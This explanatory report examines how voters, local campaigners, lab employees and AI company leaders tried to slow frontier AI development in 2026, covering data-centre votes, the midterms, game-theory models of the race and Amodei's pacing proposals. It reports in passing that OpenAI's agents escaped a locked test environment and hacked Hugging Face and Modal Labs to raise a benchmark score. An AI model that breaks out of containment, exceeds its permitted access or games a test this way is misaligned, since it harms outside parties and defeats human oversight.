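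Warnings of catastrophe may be more persuasive when they cite something that has already happened. In August 2026 the consultancy Engagious tested messages on focus groups. The first script cited Musk, Altman and Amodei, and participants thought the dangers sounded like conjecture. For the second round, the consultants replaced those citations with an account of a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) reports a "sizable persuasive effect". Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. The idea is promising but still needs to be tested in an experiment, because focus groups are small and Engagious didn't assign people to scripts at random.

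Another approach is to talk about who owns the technology. *UK Compass* tested several ways of presenting AI regulation to British voters. Only one, which presented it as a way to rein in the power of tech billionaires, appealed to supporters of both the left-wing Greens and the right-wing Reform UK. But that may only be because both groups already disliked billionaires.

### Using AI and worrying about work

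People also form opinions from their own experience. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) ran an experiment with 1,041 working-age adults in Britain. Those who were given generative AI to use became more positive about the technology and no more worried about their own jobs. This is better evidence than the polls that using AI can improve people's opinion of it. But they also became more supportive of progressive social policy, so companies may be wrong to expect satisfied users to oppose government action.

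Seeing AI do your own job may have a different effect. Battiston and colleagues describe an experiment by Anelli and others that showed workers videos of language models doing the workers' most frequent task. The videos changed support for AI regulation and a tax on automation, but not for traditional redistribution. The politicians' statements in Battiston and colleagues' own experiment were about the economy in general and didn't change how likely people thought they were to lose their jobs.

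Many workers already worry about AI without being told a story about it. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) found in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* that the average American worker sees a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years, whether or not they use it at work. That makes jobs an easy subject for campaigners, but Menon and Zhang's forecasts increased worry about unemployment without increasing support for any remedy.

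A single text can change what people believe about AI quite a lot, but it usually changes support for government action by only a few percentage points. The only long-term follow-up found no effect after two months. No study has shown that personal use of AI or worry about jobs changes policy views by more than a few points. Both may still matter more over time, because people use AI and think about their jobs every week, while most participants in these experiments read one text once. A story that people hear constantly, such as the claim that AGI is inevitable, could also matter more over time, but no experiment has tested that.

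## Has pressure from voters, communities and campaigners slowed AI development?

Most Americans already think AI is developing too fast, so campaigners for a slowdown mainly need politicians and companies to act on that opinion. Majority support doesn't guarantee that they will. After a gunman murdered 20 children at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012, about nine in ten Americans supported background checks on all gun buyers. The following April, a Senate proposal to extend the checks failed with 54 votes because it needed 60.

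### How a majority loses

Salience is how much an issue matters to people when they vote or act, as distinct from what they think about it. Many Americans who oppose gun laws will vote, donate or phone a senator because of them, while fewer supporters will. People's views on AI may also fail to lead them to act. In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, most people who said they would sign a petition about AI never did.

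Companies benefit when voters pay little attention to an issue. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, the political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied corporate takeover rules in Europe and Japan. He found that managers usually got the rules they wanted as long as few voters were paying attention, because politicians relied on the managers' expertise and lobbying. The managers' advantage shrank when an issue became prominent.

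Companies also find it easier to organise than voters do. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that a small group with a lot at stake will usually out-organise a large group whose members each have little at stake. An AI company that could lose billions of dollars to a new law will hire lobbyists, while a voter who is mildly worried about superintelligence probably won't write a letter.

The parties haven't given voters a clear choice either. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports on a February and March 2026 survey that asked 1,330 adults whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight issues better than Trump. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would have. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, and AI regulation also had the largest share of respondents (24%) who expected the two to do about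 the same. The gap is still large, but it probably has more to do with opinions of Trump and Harris than with AI.

Politicians have been divided within their parties too. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill, after governors and attorneys general from both parties had objected. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

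These obstacles matter much less when a company wants to build a data centre (a warehouse full of the computers that train and run AI) near people's homes. The neighbours care a lot, they already know each other, and a town council can reject the plan.

### Votes against data centres

In Annenberg's survey, 49% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, 21% supported them and 30% were neutral. Those strongly opposed (31%) outnumbered all supporters.

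On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centres, and the industry won one, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). CNBC described all 41 as restrictions on construction, but *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) lists 13 that favoured data centres, including four that would have rezoned residential land in Wilmington, Ohio. Voters rejected all 13 and approved 27 measures against data centres, including five full bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. Nine of these 40 results were non-binding. The industry's one win, in Harwood, North Dakota, was the defeat of a proposal to require reviews of large developments.

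These places aren't typical of America. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, counts 21 of the measures in Ohio, which already has more than 200 data centres running. Measures also tend to reach the ballot where opponents are organised. But losing 40 of 41 votes is a bad result for an industry that promises towns jobs and tax revenue. Voters had also sided against data centres in all six local votes earlier in the year.

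States have begun to act too. Maine came within one House vote of a statewide ban early in 2026, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026*. In July New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered the country's first statewide moratorium on very large data centres, ABC11's *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026) reported. The order pauses state environmental permits for them for up to a year. Hochul said in her announcement (WebWire, *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*) that she wanted time to write rules to protect electricity customers and the environment.

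### How much have communities stopped?

Several organisations count the data center projects that local opponents have blocked. Heatmap, an energy and climate news site, published its figures in *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026). McLaren (2026), *Data center cancellations double*, reports a count by a firm called Relae. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, also counts delayed projects, and its second-quarter figures appear in TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance*.

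| Source | Period in 2026 | What it counts | Projects | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | January–March | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
| TechSpot | April–June | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| McLaren | July–September | Cancelled | 16 | $64 billion |
| Heatmap News | July–September | Cancelled | – | $130 billion |
| Heatmap News | The year to early October | Cancelled | – | $260 billion |

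Relae's and Heatmap's figures for the same three months differ by a factor of two. Heatmap thinks even its own total is too low, because only about 60% of projects disclose how much they will cost. Heatmap and Data Center Watch both sell data about local opposition, so they have a commercial reason to make it look serious. But Relae's count also more than doubled, from seven cancellations in the same quarter of 2025 to 16, and local governments were directly responsible for 11 of those 16.

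The industry is large enough to keep growing despite losing $260 billion of projects. In July 2026 the market research firm Industrial Info Resources was tracking about $3 trillion of American projects due to start construction by the end of 2030, according to its *Data Centers Face 'Arc of Outrage,' But Consultant Has a Plan*. Cancellations so far would be about 9% of that. The firm's *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* found in the autumn that the reports of cancellations and moratoriums were real but "not the whole story", since construction starts were still rising fast.

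A rough calculation, with invented numbers, shows why this matters. Suppose the industry's computing power would triple every year, and opponents permanently remove 10% of it. The industry then reaches any given level of computing power later than it otherwise would, by:

ln(1/0.9) / ln 3 ≈ 0.096 years

That is about five weeks. If opponents removed half of the computing power, the delay would be about seven and a half months. Local opposition would have to stop a very large share of construction to delay AI by even a year.

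The real delay is probably shorter still, because developers can move. In October 2025 Microsoft withdrew a proposed data centre from Caledonia, Wisconsin, after residents objected, and said it would look for another site in the area. The cancellation counts don't show how many projects reappear elsewhere. But they also leave out projects that are never proposed. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes governments from Alaska to Florida restricting data centres before any developer has proposed one.

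Data centres take years to plan and build, so most projects cancelled in 2026 couldn't have trained a model that year. METR's measurements show AI progress speeding up in 2026, so any effect of opposition was too small to see. Any slowdown will come later, and only if companies can't find enough sites and electricity elsewhere.

Communities have had more success in changing the terms on which data centres are built. In January 2026 Microsoft promised to pay electricity rates high enough to cover what its data centres cost the grid, and to stop asking towns for property tax cuts. Many opponents would consider that a victory, since they are worried about bills, water and noise. Some might not object if the same model were trained in another state.

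### Did the midterms punish the AI industry?

Two networks of super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited money on elections without coordinating with candidates, spent heavily on AI in the 2026 midterms. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its biggest donors. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has a lot of support from Anthropic. Together, AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 seats in Congress. Both networks were also active in state races, according to *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026).

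Both sides had a frontier lab or its leaders behind them. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Dario Amodei personally gave Public First $1 million, and that Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that none of the money went to elections. In Olson's terms, this was mostly a fight between small groups with a lot at stake.

The biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier AI. When Bores ran for Congress, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the Democratic primary in June, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. He came second to Micah Lasher, who also supported regulation and had campaigned on AI safety.

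The networks then became more cautious. Sledge calculated that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent most of its general-election money on safe seats, which is an easy way to look successful. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows how this works for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that the AI networks imitated. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

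Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, its largest outlay in a competitive general election. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown won back a Senate seat after calling his opponent "the face of data centers". Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", though most of the Republicans that either network backed had lost.

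In *Time*'s *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) reported that opposition to data centres had helped shape key races as Democrats won control of Congress. That is plausible in Ohio and South Carolina, but Democrats did well almost everywhere. Within two days of the election, they had gained a net 262 seats in state legislatures, and many of those races presumably had nothing to do with AI. A better test would compare places that had a proposed data centre with similar places that didn't. *The Daily Yonder* found that the effect of local data centres in rural counties was mixed.

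The midterms can't have changed federal law yet, because the new Congress doesn't meet until January 2027, but they may already have changed what politicians think is safe to say. After the election, some leading House Democrats, including Jim McGovern of the Rules Committee, called for a national moratorium on new data centres, according to the Alabama Reflector. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But Leading the Future still has just over $20 million, and the industry can lobby the winners even if its money doesn't win elections.

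### Petitions, marches and hunger strikes

The data-centre votes were about buildings. Other campaigners want to stop superintelligence itself, and they have had much less success.

More than 100,000 people signed the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. They included Hinton and Bengio, the Trump ally Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. Support from both Bannon and Rice showed that opposition to superintelligence isn't confined to one party. But the chief executives of the leading labs didn't sign, and a year later their companies were still racing. No leading lab had agreed to pause after the institute's 2023 letter either.

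PauseAI, which the Dutch software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in 2023, wants an international treaty to halt the training of the most powerful models. Its protests are small. In June 2025 about 60 people gathered outside Google DeepMind's London office and held a mock trial. They accused Google of breaking a promise it had made at an international summit by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without publishing full safety information alongside it. Two months later, about 60 British politicians signed an open letter making the same complaint. Asking Google to keep its promise was a modest demand, and probably easier to support than a treaty because anyone could check whether the company had done so.

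Others have taken bigger personal risks. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco office, and Michael Trazzi did the same outside Google DeepMind in London. Trazzi wanted Hassabis to say publicly that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if the other major companies did too. A year later Hassabis backed a call by Amodei for a slowdown, but so much had happened in AI by then that there is no good reason to credit the hunger strike.

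Protests have grown since then, though from a very low base. Heaven, reporting for MIT Technology Review, watched a couple of hundred people march past the AI companies' London offices in February 2026, in one of the biggest protests against AI so far. Campaigners against data centres have recruited much faster. Data Center Watch found that the number of active local groups more than doubled in the first three months of 2026 and they now cover 49 states.

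The two movements could help each other, because a halt to construction would suit both. Senator Bernie Sanders linked their causes in December 2025, when he called for a national moratorium on data centres, partly to give democracy time to catch up with AI. But the alliance might not last, because a company could satisfy many neighbours by offering to pay for its own power plant and recycle its water, without meeting any of PauseAI's demands.

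### Can a pope slow AI down?

Pope Leo XIV took his name partly in honour of Leo XIII, whose 1891 encyclical (a formal letter on Church teaching) *Rerum Novarum* defended workers during the industrial revolution. In May 2026 Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, to protecting the human person in the age of AI.

On October 30 the pope spoke to a group of AI scientists. According to Catholic World News in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (2026), he warned against giving AI systems rights or legal personhood, because this could obscure the responsibility of the people behind them. He wanted decisions about life, freedom and the use of force to stay under human oversight. He also said that many of the ethical principles were already known, and that the world now needed institutions, especially international ones, to put them into practice.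 A government could follow all of this advice and still let companies build superintelligence, as long as people remained in charge of it.

A pope's statement won't necessarily change the minds of the Catholic Church's roughly 1.4 billion members. The best comparison is *Laudato Si'*, Pope Francis's 2015 encyclical on the environment. Nan Li and colleagues (2016) surveyed Americans before and after its publication and found no sign that it had made Catholics as a whole more worried about climate change. Conservative Catholics who had heard of it were, if anything, less worried than those who hadn't, and they thought the pope less credible on the subject.

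Leo may do better, because Americans had already taken sides on climate change in 2015 and are less divided on AI. Encyclicals can also have a slow influence through organisations. *Rerum Novarum* encouraged Catholic trade unions and, over several decades, Christian democratic parties that governed much of Europe. If *Magnifica Humanitas* has a similar influence, it will probably come long after the decisions about AGI that the labs expect to make in the next few years.

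### From "hoax" to "guardrails"

The Trump administration has changed its position on AI risk several times, but the order of events makes it hard to give campaigners the partial credit they would like.

In June 2026 an executive order created a voluntary framework for giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic could offer them again from July 1. OpenAI also limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as licensing in practice, although the executive order had disclaimed licensing.

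In September several company leaders called for more government oversight. Trump replied on September 14 that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and called efforts to limit the technology part of a "SICK conspiracy", according to the Associated Press's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (2026). That day he also called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". Three weeks later he announced a task force on AI under the director of national intelligence.

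Within a week of his party losing Congress, Trump said on *60 Minutes*, "I don't mind guardrails", and that he was open to working on them with Democrats. But he didn't want rules that put America in "a deep second position" behind China. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) said it was unclear what level of safeguards he would accept. On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but also that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

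The two main explanations for these changes are public opinion and national security. If worry about voters drove them, we would expect the president to act before an election, in public, on things voters care about, such as jobs and electricity bills. If worry about security drove them, we would expect the government to act when a dangerous model appears and reveal as little as possible.

The June controls fit the security explanation much better than the electoral one. Officials used a law meant to keep sensitive technology from foreign rivals, and they applied it to particular models, five months before the midterms. In November the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information, and that secrecy was unlikely to win votes. Anthropic's models had also become very good at finding security flaws in software, and the Associated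 Press mentions a series of recent hacks involving AI agents.

It is hard to explain by public opinion why Trump called the risks of AI a hoax in September, seven weeks before an election, when polls showed that most people wanted AI to slow down. His November remarks are the best evidence that voters influenced him, because they came just after a defeat in which data centres had been an issue. But he was also about to face a Democratic Congress, and would need Democratic votes for any AI law, including one the industry wanted. So far, only what he says has changed. The one federal action known to have taken a frontier model off the market came before the election and lasted 19 days.

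Security concerns and public opinion can still reinforce each other. A hack that frightens intelligence officials also gets on the news, and officials who want to restrict a model will find it easier if voters agree. This makes it hard to say how much each one matters, but they don't necessarily matter equally. If security officials decided that the models were safe enough, public opinion alone might not keep the controls in place.

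### How Europeans stopped GM crops

Public pressure has sometimes held back a technology that governments and large companies wanted. The best comparison with AI is probably genetically modified (GM) crops in Europe, where companies had expected to sell them as widely as in America.

Europeans didn't reject GM food immediately. In 1996 two British supermarket chains began selling a clearly labelled purée made from GM tomatoes. It was cheaper than the ordinary kind and sold well. But that March, British ministers admitted that mad cow disease had probably spread to people, after years of assuring them that beef was safe. By the time American GM soybeans arrived that autumn, unlabelled and mixed with ordinary ones, many people had stopped believing official statements about food.

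Greenpeace and other groups campaigned against the imports, and newspapers wrote about "Frankenstein food". Supermarkets then acted where governments had not. The British chain Iceland removed GM ingredients from its own-brand products in 1998, and its larger competitors followed within about a year. The sociologist Rachel Schurman argued in *Fighting "Frankenfoods"* (2004) that the structure of the industry made this possible. Supermarkets competed fiercely, depended on their reputations and had little to gain from GM ingredients, so campaigners could frighten them into dropping a product that other companies had spent years developing.

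The European Union's rules also helped, because new GM crops needed approval from a large majority of member governments and a minority could block them. In June 1999 five governments said they would block new approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing. The EU approved no new GM crops between late 1998 and 2004. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the delays had broken trade rules. Even so, European farmers outside Spain and Portugal still grow hardly any GM crops.

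Opponents of AI have some of the same advantages as opponents of GM crops. They distrust the companies and the regulators, and a town council can block a data centre by refusing a permit, much as a few governments blocked GM crops. Local opposition to data centres is therefore the closest parallel to the campaign against GM crops, and it has also been the most effective form of pressure on the AI industry.

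Frontier models are much harder to stop than GM food was. Shoppers could easily avoid GM food by buying the ordinary purée on the next shelf, while a student or office worker who gives up AI may fall behind. AI also has no equivalent of the supermarkets that stood between GM producers and shoppers, so the companies that would have to drop the product are mostly the ones that have staked everything on it. American voters have no equivalent of a bloc of five governments that can veto a new model. Some politicians also fear that losing the lead in AI would leave their countries militarily vulnerable to a rival, a fear European politicians did not have about GM maize.

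Even the campaign against GM crops succeeded only in some regions. Farmers in the United States, Brazil and Argentina planted more of them every year, and in 2012 the German chemical company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina because so many Europeans rejected the technology. Europe still imports millions of tonnes of GM soya a year to feed pigs and chickens. Similarly, residents of an Ohio town that has banned data centres can still use a chatbot that runs in another state.

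## Can people inside the companies slow the race?

Voters and campaigners can influence frontier models only indirectly, by blocking buildings or changing laws, while the people who train the models could train them more slowly. In 2026 more than a thousand of these people asked for the means to do so, and several of their chief executives agreed. But the companies have kept releasing stronger models, and a simple model from game theory helps explain why.

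### Why both companies keep going

Suppose companies A and B each choose whether to slow down or continue at full speed. The scores in this table are invented, and a higher score is better for the company.

| | B slows down | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A continues** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Both companies would rather slow down together than race each other. But if B slows down, A gets 4 points by continuing and 3 by slowing down. If B continues, A gets 1 point by continuing and none by slowing down. Whatever B does, A gets more points by continuing. The same is true for B, so they both race and get 1 point each. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, this time between companies, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the labs' position this way.

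A law can change the outcome. If the government imposes a 2-point penalty on any company that keeps racing, racing against a slow rival scores 2 instead of 4, and racing against a fast one scores −1 instead of 1. Slowing down is then better in both cases, so neither company has to trust the other.

Verification can work without a penalty if the companies face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose the scores are monthly, and the companies agree to slow down for a year but will go back to racing if one catches the other cheating. Each company gets 12 × 3 = 36 points if both keep the agreement. A company that cheats from the start and stays hidden for *k* months gets 4*k* + (12 − *k*), or 12 + 3*k*. This is more than 36 only if the cheating stays hidden for more than eight months, and a good auditor should notice sooner. A company would still gain by cheating in the final month, because its rival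 would have no time left to respond. This is a problem with AGI, since a company that expects to win outright within weeks has little reason to fear retaliation.

The companies' leaders could also change what they value. Suppose they decide that every company still racing adds to the risk of a disaster that would hurt both, and count this as a loss of 2 points per racing company. If B slows down, A now gets 3 points by slowing down and 2 by continuing. If B continues, A gets −2 by slowing down and −3 by continuing. A therefore slows down whatever B does. But if only A's leaders think this way, A slows down while B continues.

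Employees can try to bring about any of these changes by lobbying for a law, helping outside auditors, or persuading their bosses to care more about the risk.

### From Project Maven to "Pacing the Frontier"

In April 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter that cited the company's old motto, "Don't be evil", and asked it to leave Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing drone footage. About a dozen people resigned. In June Google said it wouldn't renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. But the Pentagon continued the project with other contractors, including Palantir, and in 2025 Google dropped its pledge about weapons.

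Employees at different companies later tried to act together. The Pentagon had penalised Anthropic for refusing to let it use AI for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* reports that nearly a thousand people at Google and OpenAI signed a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their employers to resist the same pressure. Both companies were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement that Anthropic had rejected.

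Thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, signed the "right to warn" letter of June 2024. They accused AI companies of retaliating against people who raised safety concerns, according to The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough*. They wanted staff to be able to report risks anonymously to boards, regulators and independent experts.

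A month earlier, journalists had revealed that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and could take back shares they had already earned if they refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, had refused to sign even though he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the practice after the reports. In 2025 California's law on frontier developers gave some employees legal protection for reporting catastrophic risks, which was part of what the letter had asked for.

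Employees first organised a big letter about the pace of development in July 2026. On July 21 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and OpenAI paused its model training.

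A week later, employees of several labs warned in a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, and the total later reached 1,386. The signatories included Amodei, Sutskever and John Schulman, another OpenAI founder who had left the company.

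The signatories wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, which is the problem in the table. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes the tools as something to use if a slowdown ever becomes necessary.

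The request was mild enough for the employers to support. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, and the company endorsed the idea in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The number of signatures therefore shows that worry about the pace is common inside the labs, but not how many employees would oppose their bosses. Some signatories went further in public. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming "intelligence explosion" to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said survival depended on coordinating to slow the race.

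Employees may have less bargaining power in future. In 2018 Google needed its AI researchers, and competitors would have been glad to hire them. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code. Once AI can do most of the research, a lab could lose many of its staff without slowing down much.

### The chief executives call for a slowdown

On September 12, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. One reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was the attack on Hugging Face, which alarmed him. He thought that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

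Amodei had seen little point in the pause that campaigners wanted in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Now he thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it making AI safer.

His plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's, so they could check whether it was keeping its promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace, with government help where the law made this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. In the game, this step is verification,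 which can't change a rival's behaviour until the rival accepts it too.

Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed with Amodei the same day. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reports that Musk posted "Dario is right" and that Altman told employees OpenAI was considering slowing down. Gibson also mentions Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had quit days earlier and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. His resignation may have influenced Amodei, but Amodei had probably already started writing such a detailed essay.

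In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) welcomed Amodei's admission that commercial incentives can make AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. In a shorter post, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) noted that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. He also rejected Amodei's comparison between evaluators like METR and the supervisors who work inside banks. Bank supervisors have influence because the government can punish a bank that ignores them, while METR can only publish what it finds.

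Amodei's next essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026), partly dealt with this objection. It outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. The government could block a model's release, or even the company's internal use of it, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. The law would also set a "speed limit" requiring a company that had built a much more capable model to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help develop the next one. Amodei still opposed a full pause, partly because he feared that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

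Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails. Anthropic went further by adopting a 14-day version of the waiting period as an experiment. It had also delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data.

### How six weeks became three days

Anthropic delayed pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

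Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated the effect using a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In the median result, dangerous capabilities arrived only two to three days later. Lifland thinks the true delay is slightly longer.

The two numbers differ because Anthropic delayed one training run and not the rest of its research. Its staff can keep running smaller experiments and finding better methods, with help from the models they already have. They can then apply what they have learned to the big run when it starts in January. The main loss is the extra help the new model would have given them during those six weeks.

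A simplified calculation with an invented speed-up shows how small that loss can be. If the new model would have made research 7% faster, Anthropic would lose about 0.07 × 42 ≈ 3 days of progress by getting it 42 days late. If it had stopped all its research for those 42 days, it would have lost all 42 days of progress.

Amodei's six weeks therefore measure how long the training run has been delayed, while Lifland's estimate is closer to the extra time everyone else gets to prepare. But postponing dangerous capabilities was only one purpose of the delay. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make the model harder to steal, that is useful even if AGI arrives only slightly later.

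Lifland and others have also estimated the effects of stronger measures. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to study the speed limit. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that independent auditors check how each company uses its computing power, and that no company use more than 15% of it to make AI more capable.

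| Measure | What it would delay | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
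| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 15% cap on computing power | Intelligence explosion | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

In these estimates, a 14-day wait slows progress more than a six-week delay because it applies to every new model and directly limits how much AI can speed up research. Its effect is still limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposals wouldn't gain the year or two he hoped for.

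These estimates all come from the AI Futures Project or use its model, so they aren't independent. They also depend on its assumption that AI will speed up research enormously. The group wants a pause as soon as possible, which gives it a reason to find Anthropic's measures inadequate, though Lifland calls the 14-day wait "non-negligible". The ranking of the measures is easier to trust than the exact number of days, because continued research clearly makes up for much of the delay to a training run.

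The cap would also free computing power that companies could use for safety research or to serve paying customers, so they would lose less by slowing down. In the game, this raises the score for slowing down instead of lowering the score for racing.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading after the delay was announced. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it counts against the claim that investors will not tolerate any restraint.

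### Is a joint slowdown legal?

Six days after Amodei's September essay, four paying chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They argue that public statements by the companies' leaders on September 12 amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors, and that slower progress would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They also cite the July letter as a sign that the coordination started earlier.

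The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that they also don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control its safety.

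Antitrust law exists partly because of games like the one in the table. Two petrol stations would both earn more if they both raised prices, but each gains by undercutting the other. The law forbids them to make a deal because their customers benefit when they compete. Amodei argues that with AI, the public would benefit from the deal. A court may find that hard to judge, and four executives publicly agreeing that progress should be slower is not the same as a contract to slow it. But the suit could make company lawyers nervous about any discussion of pace. Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government to mediate such talks "or at least enable" them.

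A law would avoid the antitrust problem, but it raises the suspicion that the companies are writing the rules to suit themselves. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has gained control of the rules meant to restrain it. A company worth more than a trillion dollars can afford audits and evaluators more easily than a start-up can, and a speed limit for everyone could help the leader stay ahead.

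Some parts of the plan are hard to reconcile with that charge. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas and doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. A company trying to capture its regulator would probably ask for the opposite. The waiting period would also affect the leading labs most, since they are the ones building much more capable models. Amodei could still be wrong about what is safe, and Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's best practices are "woefully inadequate".

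### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In early October, news broke that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate independently. Wang says she coined the term "pacing", which the July letter made popular.

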